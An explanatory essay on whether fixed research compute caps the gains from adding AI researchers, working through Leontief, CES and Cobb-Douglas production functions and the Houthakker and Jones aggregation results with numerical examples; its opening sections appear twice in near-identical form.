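# Do fixed-compute experiments make AI research rigid? The Houthakker and Jones aggregation results

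## What does it mean for an experiment, or a whole research program, to be rigid?

A production function is a formula for the most output that can be produced from given amounts of each input. Economists devised such formulas for farms, factories and whole economies, and a small group of them now apply the same tools to artificial intelligence (AI) research. The output is better algorithms, and the inputs are cognitive labor (L) and research compute (K). Cognitive labor is the thinking work of human or AI researchers. Research compute is the computing power a laboratory spends on experiments, excluding final training runs and serving users. In the older literature, K is capital, such as machines and buildings. AI systems can now do part of the researchers' work, so L could grow very fast while K grows only as fast as people can build chips and data centers. How much faster would research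 then go?

### The argument from the single experiment

One common view is that adding AI researchers without adding compute would hardly speed up AI research. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the sceptic's case for this view but ends up rejecting it. The sceptic argues that nobody can work out in advance which idea will improve a model, so somebody has to run experiments, which take compute. A laboratory can use its compute more efficiently for a while, but past a certain point it makes no difference how many AI researchers are writing code. The sceptic adds that ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory that already runs its experiments as efficiently as it can will need more and more of them for each advance, and will slow down. This second argument concerns the supply of ideas and would also apply to a field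 that used no computers. Rigidity is the earlier claim that extra researchers stop being useful because compute has stayed the same.

Experiments use most of a laboratory's research compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in 2024 and 10% to final training runs. They write that a bottleneck could arise if experimental compute and the capabilities of AI models are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without more of the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises the same possibility but leaves it out of its model, deferring it to later work.

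Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report arguments for and against labor and compute being complements. Sceptics argue that they are, because ideas must eventually be tested with compute-intensive experiments. The opposing argument is that more labor can replace some experiments, because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose among them better and settle many questions with small runs.

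Both reasons can be true, because the sceptics' reason is about a single experiment and the opposing reason is about a research portfolio, the mix of experiments and methods that a laboratory runs with its labor and compute. Training a particular model on a particular quantity of text takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a second researcher watching the run does not reduce that number. The plain form of the bottleneck argument moves from the experiment to the portfolio without a premise connecting the two. The inference might still be good, but it needs support, and we need an exact definition of "rigid" to see what kind.

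### Degrees of rigidity

A technique is one way of producing something. The most rigid sort is a Leontief technique, after the economist Wassily Leontief, which needs its inputs in fixed proportions. HET Website's *Technology and Substitution*, part of a site on the history of economic thought, illustrates it with the digging of a pit: one man needs one spade, a second man without a spade digs nothing, and neither does a second spade without a man. If a unit of output takes v units of compute and u units of labor, then output is

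Y = min(K/v, L/u),

the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets. Take a method that needs 2 units of compute and 2 of labor per project. With 100 of each it completes 50 projects. With 100 compute and 400 labor it still completes 50, and 300 units of labor stand idle. The word "bottleneck" has a precise sense in this setting: in *Fixed Coefficients Production Function*, an encyclopedia entry, it names whichever input yields the minimum.

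Most production is less strict than that, and economists measure how flexible it is by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in 1932 and 1933. It is the percentage change in the ratio of inputs a cost-minimizing producer uses when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory with σ = 0 keeps using the same compute per researcher. With σ = 0.5 it uses about 41% more per researcher, with σ = 1 twice as much, and with σ = 2 four times as much. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how compute per employee at AI firms changed as the relative price changed.

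To turn σ into a forecast one needs a production function that has it as a parameter. The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function,

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ is the weight on compute. (Some textbooks, and HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, give ρ the opposite sign.) When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. The labor term then drops out of the formula, and output approaches a ceiling that depends on compute alone. When σ is exactly 1 the formula needs a limiting argument, which turns it into the Cobb-Douglas function,

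Y = K^θ · L^(1−θ).

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. Quadrupling labor with compute fixed doubles output if θ = 1/2, but raises it by only 41% if θ = 3/4. In both cases, adding enough labor can raise output to any level. Any production function with constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output) and σ = 1 throughout must be Cobb-Douglas.

The differences start small and become very large. In the table, compute stays at 100, the weights are equal, and each function gives 100 when labor is also 100.

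| Labor | Leontief (σ = 0) | CES (σ = 0.5, ρ = −1) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1, θ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 188 | 400 |
| Without limit | 100 | 200 | no ceiling |

So the sceptic does not have to show that a research program is as rigid as an experiment. Any σ that stays below 1 leaves a ceiling, although the ceiling is high if σ is close to 1. The defender of rapid progress can concede that σ is 0 for every experiment in the program, but needs σ to be at least 1 for the program as a whole over the range that matters.

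### Four rigid methods in one laboratory

Whether that concession is safe depends on what a laboratory can do by choosing among rigid methods. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has three Leontief methods, and each project yields 1 unit of progress whichever method it uses. Method A takes 4 units of compute and 1 of labor, as when a researcher launches many variants and keeps the best. Method B takes 2 of each. Method C takes 1 unit of compute and 4 of labor, because researchers think longer beforehand, run small experiments, and stop a run as soon as it looks hopeless.

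With 100 units of compute and 100 units of labor, method B completes 50 projects and uses up both inputs. Method A runs out of compute after 25 projects, and method C runs out of labor after 25. Mixing A and C also yields fewer projects than B, since 20 of each use up both inputs and total 40.

If labor rises to 400 and the laboratory knows only method B, output stays at 50, as the sceptic says. But the laboratory also knows C, and 100 compute and 400 labor are just enough for 100 projects of type C, so output doubles. Each project of type C is as rigid as each project of type B was, and none of them could absorb an extra researcher. The flexibility comes from the choice between types of project. Economists use the term "putty-clay" for a related idea, that a producer has many ways to build before building starts and few afterwards.

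The local production function gives the most that one technique can produce from given inputs. For B, it is min(K/2, L/2). The global production function gives the most that anyone can produce by choosing among all known techniques, including mixtures of them. In this example, with compute at 100, the best output is 25 with 25 labor (all A), 50 with 100 labor (all B) and 100 with 400 labor (all C). All three outputs equal half the square root of K times L, which is a Cobb-Douglas function with θ = 1/2, scaled by one half.

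Between these points the match is close but not exact. At 200 labor, the laboratory does best with 33.3 projects each of types B and C, which use all the compute and labor and give an output of 66.7. The Cobb-Douglas curve gives 70.7. The shortfall of about 6% comes from having only a few methods. With more methods in between, the straight segments would be shorter and closer to the curve. According to HET Website, a smooth production function is the limit reached when every ratio of inputs has its own method.

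Prices lead to the same result as quantities. Suppose labor costs 1 dollar a unit. When compute also costs 1 dollar, a project costs 4 dollars by method B and 5 by either of the others, so the laboratory chooses B and uses equal amounts of the two inputs. When compute costs 4 dollars, a project costs 8 dollars by method C, 10 by B and 17 by A, so the laboratory switches to C and uses four units of labor for each unit of compute. A fourfold change in relative price causes a fourfold change in the ratio of inputs, so σ = 1 for the laboratory even though σ = 0 for each method it uses.

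The flexibility ends at 400 units of labor. With 1,000 units, the laboratory can still complete at most 100 projects, all of type C, and 600 units of labor sit idle. The Cobb-Douglas curve would give 158 projects. Method C uses the least compute per project of the methods the laboratory knows, so beyond 400 units of labor the global production function is as flat as a local one. Anyone who fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to the range from 25 to 400 and extended it further would have overestimated output, and nothing in the data would have revealed the error.

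Suppose next that someone finds method D, which takes half a unit of compute and 8 of labor. The laboratory with 1,000 labor can then run 50 projects of type C and 100 of type D, a total of 150, compared with 158 on the curve. With 1,600 labor it runs only D and completes 200, the same as on the curve. D raises the ceiling from 100 to 200 but does not remove it. How rigid the laboratory is at 1,000 labor therefore depends on which methods it knows, and the idle 600 units of labor could be used to look for D. Forethought gives roughly this reply to the sceptic, arguing that a flood of AI researchers might add little at first, until they had reorganized the work around methods that suit an abundance of labor.

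### Where the example could mislead

The arithmetic shows that rigid experiments do not always make a rigid program. It does not show that AI laboratories are flexible, because the result depends on three features that I built into the example.

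## What does it mean for an experiment, or a whole research program, to be rigid?

A production function gives the most output that can be produced from given amounts of each input. Economists devised such functions for farms, factories and whole economies, and a small group of them now apply the same tools to artificial intelligence (AI) research. There, the output is better algorithms. The inputs are cognitive labor (L), which is the thinking work of human or AI researchers, and research compute (K), which is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. In the older literature, K is capital, meaning machines and buildings. AI systems can now do part of the researchers' work, so L could grow very fast while K grows only as fast as people can build chips and data centers. The question is how much faster research would then go.

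### The argument from the single experiment

One common view is that AI research would hardly speed up if a laboratory added AI researchers but no compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptic's argument for this view but concludes that it is doubtful. The sceptic argues that researchers can't work out in advance which ideas will improve a model, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. A laboratory can use its compute more efficiently for a while, but past a certain point extra AI researchers stop being useful because compute has stayed the same. This part of the argument is the claim that research is rigid. The sceptic adds that ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory that already runs its experiments as efficiently as it can will need more and more of them for each advance, and will slow down. That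 claim is about the supply of ideas and would also apply to a field that used no computers.

Experiments use most of a laboratory's research compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in 2024 and 10% to final training runs. They say a bottleneck could arise if experimental compute and the capabilities of AI models are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without more of the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises the same possibility but leaves modeling it for later work.

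Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report arguments for and against treating research labor and compute as complements. Sceptics argue that they are complements because ideas must eventually be tested in compute-intensive experiments. The opposing argument is that more labor can replace some experiments, because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose among them better and settle questions with small runs.

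Both reasons can be true, because the sceptics' reason is about a single experiment and the opposing reason is about a research portfolio, the mix of experiments and methods that a laboratory runs with its labor and compute. Training a particular model on a particular quantity of text takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a second researcher watching the run does not reduce that number. The plain form of the bottleneck argument goes from the experiment to the portfolio without a premise that connects them. The inference might still be good, but it needs support, and to see what kind, we have to define "rigid" exactly.

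### Degrees of rigidity

A technique is one way of producing something. The most rigid sort is a Leontief technique, after the economist Wassily Leontief, which needs its inputs in fixed proportions. HET Website's *Technology and Substitution*, part of a site on the history of economic thought, illustrates it with the digging of a pit: one man needs one spade, a second man without a spade digs nothing, and a second spade without a man is no use either. If a unit of output takes v units of compute and u units of labor, then output is

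Y = min(K/v, L/u),

the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets. Take a method that needs 2 units of compute and 2 of labor per project. With 100 of each it completes 50 projects. With 100 compute and 400 labor it still completes 50, and 300 units of labor stand idle. The word "bottleneck" has a precise sense in this setting: in *Fixed Coefficients Production Function*, an encyclopedia entry, it means whichever input yields the minimum.

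Most production is less strict than that. Economists measure how strict it is with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in 1932 and 1933. It is the percentage change in the ratio of inputs used by a producer minimizing its costs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory with σ = 0 uses the same compute per researcher as before. With σ = 0.5 it uses about 41% more per researcher, with σ = 1 twice as much, and with σ = 2 four times as much. Whitfill and Wu use this relation to estimate σ from how compute per employee changed at AI firms as the relative price changed.

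To turn σ into a forecast one needs a production function that has it as a parameter. The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function,

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ is the weight on compute. (Some textbooks, and HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, give ρ the opposite sign.) When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. The labor term then drops out of the formula, and output approaches a ceiling that depends on compute alone. When σ is exactly 1 the formula needs a limiting argument, which turns it into the Cobb-Douglas function,

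Y = K^θ · L^(1−θ).

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. Quadrupling labor on the same compute doubles output if θ = 1/2, but raises it by only 41% if θ = 3/4. In both cases, output can grow without limit as labor increases. Any production function with constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output) and σ = 1 throughout must be Cobb-Douglas.

The differences start small and become very large. In the table, compute stays at 100, the weights are equal, and each function gives 100 when labor is also 100.

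| Labor | Leontief (σ = 0) | CES (σ = 0.5, ρ = −1) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1, θ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 188 | 400 |
| Without limit | 100 | 200 | no ceiling |

The sceptic can therefore accept that a research program is less rigid than an experiment, because any σ that stays below 1 still leaves a ceiling, although the ceiling is high if σ is close to 1. The defender of rapid progress can concede that σ is 0 for every experiment, but needs σ to be at or near 1 for the whole program over the range that matters.

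### Four rigid methods in one laboratory

Whether that concession is safe depends on what a laboratory can do by choosing among rigid methods. A small invented example is enough to check the logic. The laboratory has three Leontief methods, and a project yields 1 unit of progress under any of them. Method A takes 4 units of compute and 1 of labor, as in a broad sweep where a researcher launches many variants and keeps the best. Method B takes 2 units of each. Method C takes 1 unit of compute and 4 of labor, as when researchers think longer beforehand, run small experiments, and stop a run as soon as it looks hopeless.

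With 100 units of compute and 100 units of labor, method B completes 50 projects and uses up both inputs. Method A completes 25 before compute runs out, and method C completes 25 before labor runs out. Mixing A and C also completes fewer projects than B, at most 40, because 20 of each use up both inputs.

If labor rises to 400 and the laboratory knows only method B, output stays at 50 projects, as the sceptic says. But the laboratory also knows C, and 100 compute with 400 labor is just what 100 projects of type C require, so output doubles. Projects of type C are as rigid as projects of type B, and no single experiment of either type could absorb an extra researcher. The flexibility comes from the choice between methods. Economists use the term "putty-clay" for a related idea, a technology that gives a producer many ways to build before building starts and few afterwards.

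The local production function gives the most that one technique can produce from given amounts of compute and labor. For B, it is min(K/2, L/2). The global production function gives the most that anyone can produce by choosing among all known techniques, including mixtures of them. With compute at 100, the best output is 25 at 25 labor (all A), 50 at 100 labor (all B) and 100 at 400 labor (all C). All three outputs equal ½√(KL), which is a Cobb-Douglas function with θ = 1/2.

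Between these points the match is close but not exact. At 200 labor, the laboratory does best with 33.3 projects each of types B and C, which uses all the compute and labor and gives an output of 66.7. The Cobb-Douglas curve gives 70.7. The shortfall of about 6% comes from having only a few methods. With more methods in between, the straight segments would be shorter and lie closer to the curve. According to HET Website, a smooth production function is the limit reached when every ratio of inputs has its own method.

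We can check this with prices. Suppose labor costs 1 dollar a unit. When compute also costs 1 dollar, a project costs 4 dollars by method B and 5 by A or C, so the laboratory chooses B and uses equal amounts of labor and compute. When compute costs 4 dollars, a project costs 8 dollars by method C, 10 by B and 17 by A, so the laboratory switches to C and uses four units of labor for each unit of compute. The relative price and the ratio of inputs have both changed fourfold, so σ measured across that change is 1 for the laboratory, even though it is 0 for each method.

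This flexibility ends at 400 units of labor. With 1,000 units, the laboratory can still complete at most 100 projects, all of type C, and 600 units of labor sit idle. The Cobb-Douglas curve would give 158 projects. Method C uses the least compute per project of any method the laboratory knows, so beyond 400 units of labor the global production function is as flat as a local one. A Cobb-Douglas function fitted to the range from 25 to 400 would overestimate output beyond that range, and the data used to fit it would show no sign of the problem.

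Suppose next that someone finds method D, which takes half a unit of compute and 8 of labor. The laboratory with 1,000 labor can immediately run 50 projects of type C and 100 of type D, for 150 in all. With 1,600 labor it runs only D and completes 200, which is again the value on the curve. D raises the ceiling from 100 to 200 but does not remove it. How rigid the laboratory is at 1,000 labor therefore depends on which methods it knows, and the 600 labor that is idle without D could change that by looking for it. Forethought gives roughly this reply to the sceptic, arguing that a large influx of AI researchers might add little at first, until they had reorganized the work around methods that suit abundant labor.

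### When rigidity does carry over

The example shows that rigid experiments do not always make a research program rigid. It does not show whether AI laboratories are flexible, because its invented numbers favor flexibility. In every method, the compute requirement multiplied by the labor requirement equals 4, so the best outputs fall on a Cobb-Douglas curve. With other numbers, a laboratory can have a choice of methods and still gain very little from it. If C is replaced by a method that takes 1.8 compute and 4 labor, 400 labor yields 55.6 projects instead of 100, and quadrupling the workforce adds only 11% to output.

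The example also treats a unit of progress from A as interchangeable with a unit from C. Suppose instead that progress needs both kinds of project in equal numbers, because broad sweeps turn up effects that only careful analysis can explain. A pair, one of each, takes 5 units of compute and 5 of labor. The laboratory completes 20 pairs with 100 units of each input, and still only 20 with 100 units of compute and 400 of labor, so the program is as rigid as its individual projects.

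The sceptics' point about testing challenges a different assumption, that there is always another method that needs less compute. If every advance must end in a confirming run that takes 1 unit of compute, then 100 units allow 100 advances, and no discovery of the D kind can raise that number. A strong version of this view holds that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those that use a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest training runs.

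The dispute therefore depends on the range of possible methods. The economists Hendrik Houthakker, in 1955, and Charles Jones, in 2005, showed that rigid techniques can add up to a Cobb-Douglas function without hand-picked numbers, under conditions that include a Pareto distribution of the techniques' productivities. In this distribution, the share of techniques with a productivity above x is (m/x)^α, where m is the lowest productivity and α is the tail exponent. If m is 1 and α is 2, one technique in 4 has a productivity above 2, one in 100 above 10, and one in 10,000 above 100. If α is 1, the shares are one in 2, one in 10 and one in 100, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. From here on, α is the exponent for labor productivity and β is the exponent for compute productivity.

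From B to C to D, the number of projects per unit of compute doubled each time, from 1/2 to 1 to 2. A Pareto tail suits such a sequence because the chance that a technique is at least twice as good as the best known one, if it beats it at all, stays the same as the best improves, even though techniques that beat it become rarer. When the exponent is 2, that chance is one in four, whether the best known technique has a productivity of 10 or 10,000. Adult height has no such tail, since many people are taller than 180 centimeters but nobody is twice that height.

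## How did Houthakker get a flexible industry from rigid firms?

The laboratory with four methods followed a Cobb-Douglas curve because its numbers were taken from one. Houthakker (1955), in *The Pareto Distribution and the Cobb-Douglas Production Function in Activity Analysis*, derived the same kind of function without placing the techniques along any curve. Activity analysis, the field in his title, treats production as a list of recipes with fixed ingredients. The field's founding text is the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1951 conference volume.

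### An industry of rigid firms

Every firm in the model makes the same product with a single Leontief technique, which takes k units of capital and l units of labor per unit of output. Firms differ widely in k and l. Each firm also has a maximum output, or capacity, however much capital and labor it gets. Something other than capital and labor must cause this limit, and according to ten Raa (2021), in *Activity Analysis*, Houthakker suggested entrepreneurial resources. Capital and labor can move freely between firms, and the industry has K units of capital and L units of labor in total.

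Applied to a laboratory, the model treats each research method as a firm and compute as capital. The capacity limit then means that one method can yield a limited amount of progress, which may or may not be true of AI research.

Houthakker's main assumption concerns how much capacity exists at each combination of k and l. He gave it the density

y(k, l) = μ · k^(κ−1) · l^(λ−1),

where μ, κ and λ are positive constants. Firms whose needs fall in a small rectangle around (k, l), with sides dk and dl, have a combined capacity of y(k, l) · dk · dl. The constant μ sets the overall amount of capacity, while κ and λ determine how scarce the frugal firms are. If κ and λ are both 1, the density is the same everywhere, so capacity is spread evenly over all combinations of needs.

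This density implies a Pareto law for labor productivity. Summing it over all labor needs from zero to l gives a capacity proportional to l^λ. A firm that needs l units of labor per unit of output has a labor productivity of 1/l, so the capacity with a labor productivity above x is proportional to x^(−λ), which is the Pareto formula with tail exponent λ. The same steps give a Pareto law for capital productivity with exponent κ. In the notation for AI research, λ is α and κ is β.

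The assumption concerns capacity, not the number of firms, so a few large and very productive firms could produce the same tail as many small ones. The density is also a product of a term in k and a term in l, so a firm's labor need doesn't help predict its capital need. In the four-method laboratory, a method that used less compute always used more labor. Houthakker's industry has no such trade-off built in, and some of its firms need more of both capital and labor per unit of output than others do.

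### Which firms run, and what they add up to

Suppose the industry produces as much as it can from K and L. Let r be the extra output it would get from one more unit of capital, and w the extra output from one more unit of labor. These act as prices, measured in units of output. The k units of capital and l units of labor that a firm uses to make one unit of output could have made rk + wl units elsewhere. The industry therefore gains by running a firm at full capacity if this sum is below 1 and shutting it down if the sum is above 1. Agaltsov, Molchanov and Shananin (2017), in *Inverse problems in models of resource distribution*, state the rule for any number of inputs and any distribution of capacity, and point out that a competitive market leads to the same allocation. The result therefore applies both to a manager allocating compute and staff within one organization and to an industry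 of separate firms.

The totals follow by adding up over all firms with rk + wl of at most 1:

Y = ∬ μ · k^(κ−1) · l^(λ−1) dk dl

K = ∬ k · μ · k^(κ−1) · l^(λ−1) dk dl

L = ∬ l · μ · k^(κ−1) · l^(λ−1) dk dl.

The prices enter these integrals only through the boundary. To get them out, measure each firm's needs by their cost, with u = rk for capital and v = wl for labor. The boundary becomes u + v = 1, which is the same triangle at every price, and the first integral becomes

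Y = μ · D · r^(−κ) · w^(−λ),

where D is the integral of u^(κ−1) · v^(λ−1) over the triangle, a number that depends only on κ and λ.

Next, consider what the industry spends on capital, which is rK. Each running firm spends u per unit of output, so rK equals Y times the average of u over the running capacity. That average works out at κ/(κ+λ+1), and the average of v at λ/(κ+λ+1). When κ and λ are both 1, the averages are simply the center of gravity of the triangle, which lies at one third on each axis. So

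rK = [κ/(κ+λ+1)] · Y and wL = [λ/(κ+λ+1)] · Y.

Neither share depends on prices. Dividing one equation by the other gives K/L = (κ/λ) · (w/r), so the industry's σ is exactly 1, although every firm in it has a σ of 0.

The last step removes the prices. Solve the two equations for r and w, put the results into the formula for Y, and collect the powers of Y on one side:

Y = A · K^(κ/(κ+λ+1)) · L^(λ/(κ+λ+1)).

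In Houthakker's theorem, the constant A depends on μ, κ and λ, and θ is κ/(κ+λ+1), but the exponent on labor is less than 1 − θ.

The third step works because of the power law. A change in prices stretches or squeezes the triangle of running firms along its two axes, and a power law keeps its shape under stretching, apart from a constant factor. With most other distributions, a fall in the wage would bring in a set of firms with a different average cost structure, so the shares would change and σ would move away from 1. Agaltsov and colleagues cite a uniqueness theorem by which, if capacity does not grow too fast with input needs, two different distributions of capacity cannot lead to the same profits at all output prices, even over a narrow range of relative input prices. An industry of this kind that is exactly Cobb-Douglas at every scale must therefore have Houthakker's distribution. Real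 distributions are never exactly Pareto, so the practical question is how close to Cobb-Douglas an industry is when its tail is only approximately Pareto.

### Eight times the labor

The case κ = λ = 1 is simple enough to follow firm by firm. Both exponents are 1/3, so Y = A · (KL)^(1/3). In an invented industry with μ = 0.6 and capital fixed at 100 units, an eightfold rise in labor, from 100 to 800 units, doubles output.

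| | 100 labor | 800 labor |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 30 | 60 |
| Price of capital, r | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wage, w | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Highest capital need among running firms | 10 | 5 |
| Highest labor need among running firms | 10 | 40 |

At first a firm runs if k + l is at most 10. A firm that needs 8 units of capital and 1 of labor has a cost of 0.9, so it runs. A firm that needs 2 of capital and 20 of labor has a cost of 2.2, so it is idle. After the influx of labor, the first firm's cost rises to 1.625 and it closes, because its capital is now worth more elsewhere. The second firm's cost falls to 0.9 and it starts up.

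The extra output comes from capital moving between firms, while each firm's input requirements stay fixed. Firms that produced 8.6 of the original 30 units of output shut down. They used about 6.4 units of capital per unit of output, so their closure frees 55 of the industry's 100 units of capital. The firms that open use only 1.4 units of capital per unit of output, so they produce 38.6 units with the same 55. They also use about 19 units of labor per unit of output, ten times as much as the firms they replace. The other 21.4 units of output come from firms that run throughout with the same inputs as before.

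Ten Raa's example of such a change is German unification, which made labor in Germany more abundant relative to capital. As labor gets cheaper, techniques that use a lot of it become profitable, and some of the old ones become unprofitable. He adds that this describes what the economy could have produced, and that the actual economy may have followed a less efficient path.

How much the industry gains from extra labor depends on both tail exponents.

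| κ (capital) | λ (labor) | Exponent on capital | Exponent on labor | Output after eightfold labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | × 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | × 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | × 1.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | × 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | × 2.7 |

A higher λ makes extra labor more useful, even though it means that firms with very high labor productivity are rarer. This is because firms that need more labor per unit of output become worth running when the wage falls, and with a high λ these firms have a lot of capacity. For a laboratory that suddenly has many more AI researchers, the corresponding question is how much they can do with methods that take a lot of thinking and little compute.

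For researchers to keep substituting for compute, some projects must need very little of it. Agaltsov and colleagues warn that the distribution behind the Cobb-Douglas function has a "horn of plenty", because some capacity exists at input needs arbitrarily close to zero. In the invented industry, raising labor from 100 to 100,000 raises output to 300, and every firm still running then needs less than 1 unit of capital per unit of output. If no firm needed less than 1, output would stop at 100, the same ceiling that confirming runs put on the laboratory. The warning matters much less for small changes, which mostly shift production between firms with moderately low input needs.

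### What the capacity limits do

The exponents in Houthakker's function add up to less than 1, so the industry has decreasing returns to scale. If the invented industry doubles both its capital and its labor from 100 to 200, output rises 59%, from 30 to 47.6. The good firms were already at capacity, and Jones explains that the industry can expand only by adding firms of lower quality. The worst firms in operation needed 10 units of inputs in total per unit of output before the doubling and 12.6 after it.

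Capacity limits also explain why inefficient firms operate. Suppose one firm needs 1 unit of capital and 1 of labor to make a unit of output, and another needs 4 of capital and 5 of labor. At the original prices, a unit of output costs 0.2 at the first firm and 0.9 at the second. But once the first firm reaches capacity, the remaining capital and labor have to be used elsewhere, so the second firm is worth running.

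A firm's owner keeps the difference between the price of its output and its cost, which is 0.8 per unit for the first firm and 0.1 for the second. Across the industry, capital receives κ/(κ+λ+1) of output, labor receives λ/(κ+λ+1), and the owners of firms better than the marginal one receive 1/(κ+λ+1). In the worked case each of the three gets a third, or 10 units before the influx of labor and 20 after. Ten Raa calls the pattern Ricardian, after David Ricardo's account of why fertile land earns a rent once farmers must also cultivate worse land.

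When κ and λ are large, the rent share is small and returns to scale are nearly constant. With both at 10, the rent share is 1/21, or about 5%, and the exponents add up to about 0.95. Very efficient firms are then so rare that most of the running capacity is close to breaking even, and the next firm to open is almost as efficient as the average one already open.

Houthakker's result depends on capacity limits. Without them, ten Raa explains, a single firm whose proportions matched the industry's supply of capital and labor would do all the producing. More generally, an industry with two scarce inputs never needs more than two techniques at once if it can run each one at any scale, as when the four-method laboratory with 200 units of labor mixed B and C. Houthakker's smooth function comes from thousands of firms producing at once, which they do because each has limited capacity. Agaltsov and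 colleagues report that no distribution of capacity in a model of this kind can produce a CES function with constant returns to scale.

A capacity limit makes sense for a mine or a shipyard, but less so for an idea, which anyone can use any number of times. Jones therefore left it out of his version.

### Johansen and Sato

Economists used the model to study real industries. *The distribution approach to the aggregation of production functions* (1987) credits Houthakker with starting this line of work, Leif Johansen with elaborating it in 1972, and Kazuo Sato with extending it in 1975.

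Johansen combined Houthakker's idea with the putty-clay view of investment, in which firms choose what equipment to build over years, but over weeks or months can choose only which existing units to run. Houthakker's calculation applies to the short-run choice, and economists call the result a short-run industry production function. Førsund and Vislie (2011), in *From Macro Growth to Disaggregated Production Studies*, list irreversibility, sunk cost, rigidity and differences between firms among the central ideas of Johansen's program. The model has also been used in applied work. Agaltsov and colleagues mention a study of the crisis of the Norwegian tanker fleet in the 1960s, and Kerstens et al. (2024) used data on American fishing vessels to develop a planning model for curbing overfishing.

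Johansen's method does not depend on a Pareto distribution. An analyst who knows the input needs and capacity of every ship can add them up directly to find the shape of the industry's production function. Hildenbrand and Neyman (1982), in *Integrals of production sets*, describe this geometrically. Each unit's options form a line segment from idle to full capacity, and the industry's options are the sum of these segments.

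Sato relaxed Houthakker's other assumption, that firms are completely rigid, by letting each firm substitute a little between capital and labor. He also allowed distributions other than Pareto's. According to ten Raa, Sato had already shown in a 1969 paper that firms with a CES function can add up to an industry with a CES function and a higher elasticity of substitution than any of the firms has. So reallocation between firms can add flexibility even when the firms already have some.

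Much of this later literature uses a simpler model than Houthakker's, in which capital stays inside each firm and only labor moves. Brown (1980) describes it in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*. A firm runs if its labor productivity at least equals the wage, and if labor productivity has a Pareto tail with exponent α, output is proportional to L^(α/(α+1)). With α = 1, eight times the labor raises output 2.8 times, compared with 2 times in the worked case above. The simpler model suits factories, whose machines stay in place, but Houthakker's model, in which both inputs move, fits research better because a laboratory can move compute from one experiment to another overnight.

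*Simple efficiency‑distribution models of production, with an application to robotics* (2022) uses this approach to study how vulnerable human wages are to robots that can replace workers. It cites as one advantage that the method needs no measure of the capital stock, only observed productivities and the share of output that goes to the variable inputs.

Brown was less favorable in 1980. He wrote that the approach moves the burden of proof from the production function to the distribution of capacity, which must keep its form for the estimates to mean much. He doubted that this was safe to assume, and asked whether the firms that enter an industry have the same distribution of productivity as those that leave it. Technical progress that saves more of one input than the other would change the slope of the Pareto curve, and with it the exponents. He also thought the distribution was at least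 as hard to estimate as the production function it was meant to explain, and he judged that not all of Sato's estimates were acceptable.

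## How did Jones get the same result from choosing the best technique?

Once one team at a laboratory finds a way to compare two training recipes with less compute, every other team can use it. Houthakker's capacity limits rule out this kind of reuse. Jones (2005) dropped those limits in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. His producer knows many rigid techniques and can put all its capital and labor into the best one. This again gives a Cobb-Douglas function, but with constant returns to scale.

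In Jones's notation a technique is a pair of numbers, b for output per unit of capital and a for output per unit of labor. A producer with K and L who uses it gets

Y = min(b·K, a·L).

This is the Leontief formula above, written with productivities instead of input needs (b = 1/v and a = 1/u). Jones is thinking of whole economies or firms. In the examples below, the producer is a laboratory, K is its research compute, and a technique is a research method.

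### Choosing from a menu

Jones begins with a version that involves no chance. The producer faces a menu of techniques described by

b = N·a^(−η).

N sets how good the menu of methods is overall, and η sets the tradeoff between labor and compute productivity. A method with 1% more output per unit of labor has η% less per unit of compute.

Whatever method the laboratory picks, it will want b·K to equal a·L. If b·K were larger, some compute would sit idle, and the laboratory could do better by moving to a method with a higher a and a lower b. Setting the two equal and substituting the menu for b gives a = (N·K/L)^(1/(1+η)). Output is a·L, so

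Y = N^(1/(1+η)) · K^(1/(1+η)) · L^(η/(1+η)).

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with θ = 1/(1+η). The four-method laboratory was a small sample from such a menu. Each method's compute and labor needs multiplied to 4, so a·b was 1/4 for every method, which means η was 1 and N was 1/4. The formula then gives ½√(KL), the curve that the laboratory's best outputs followed.

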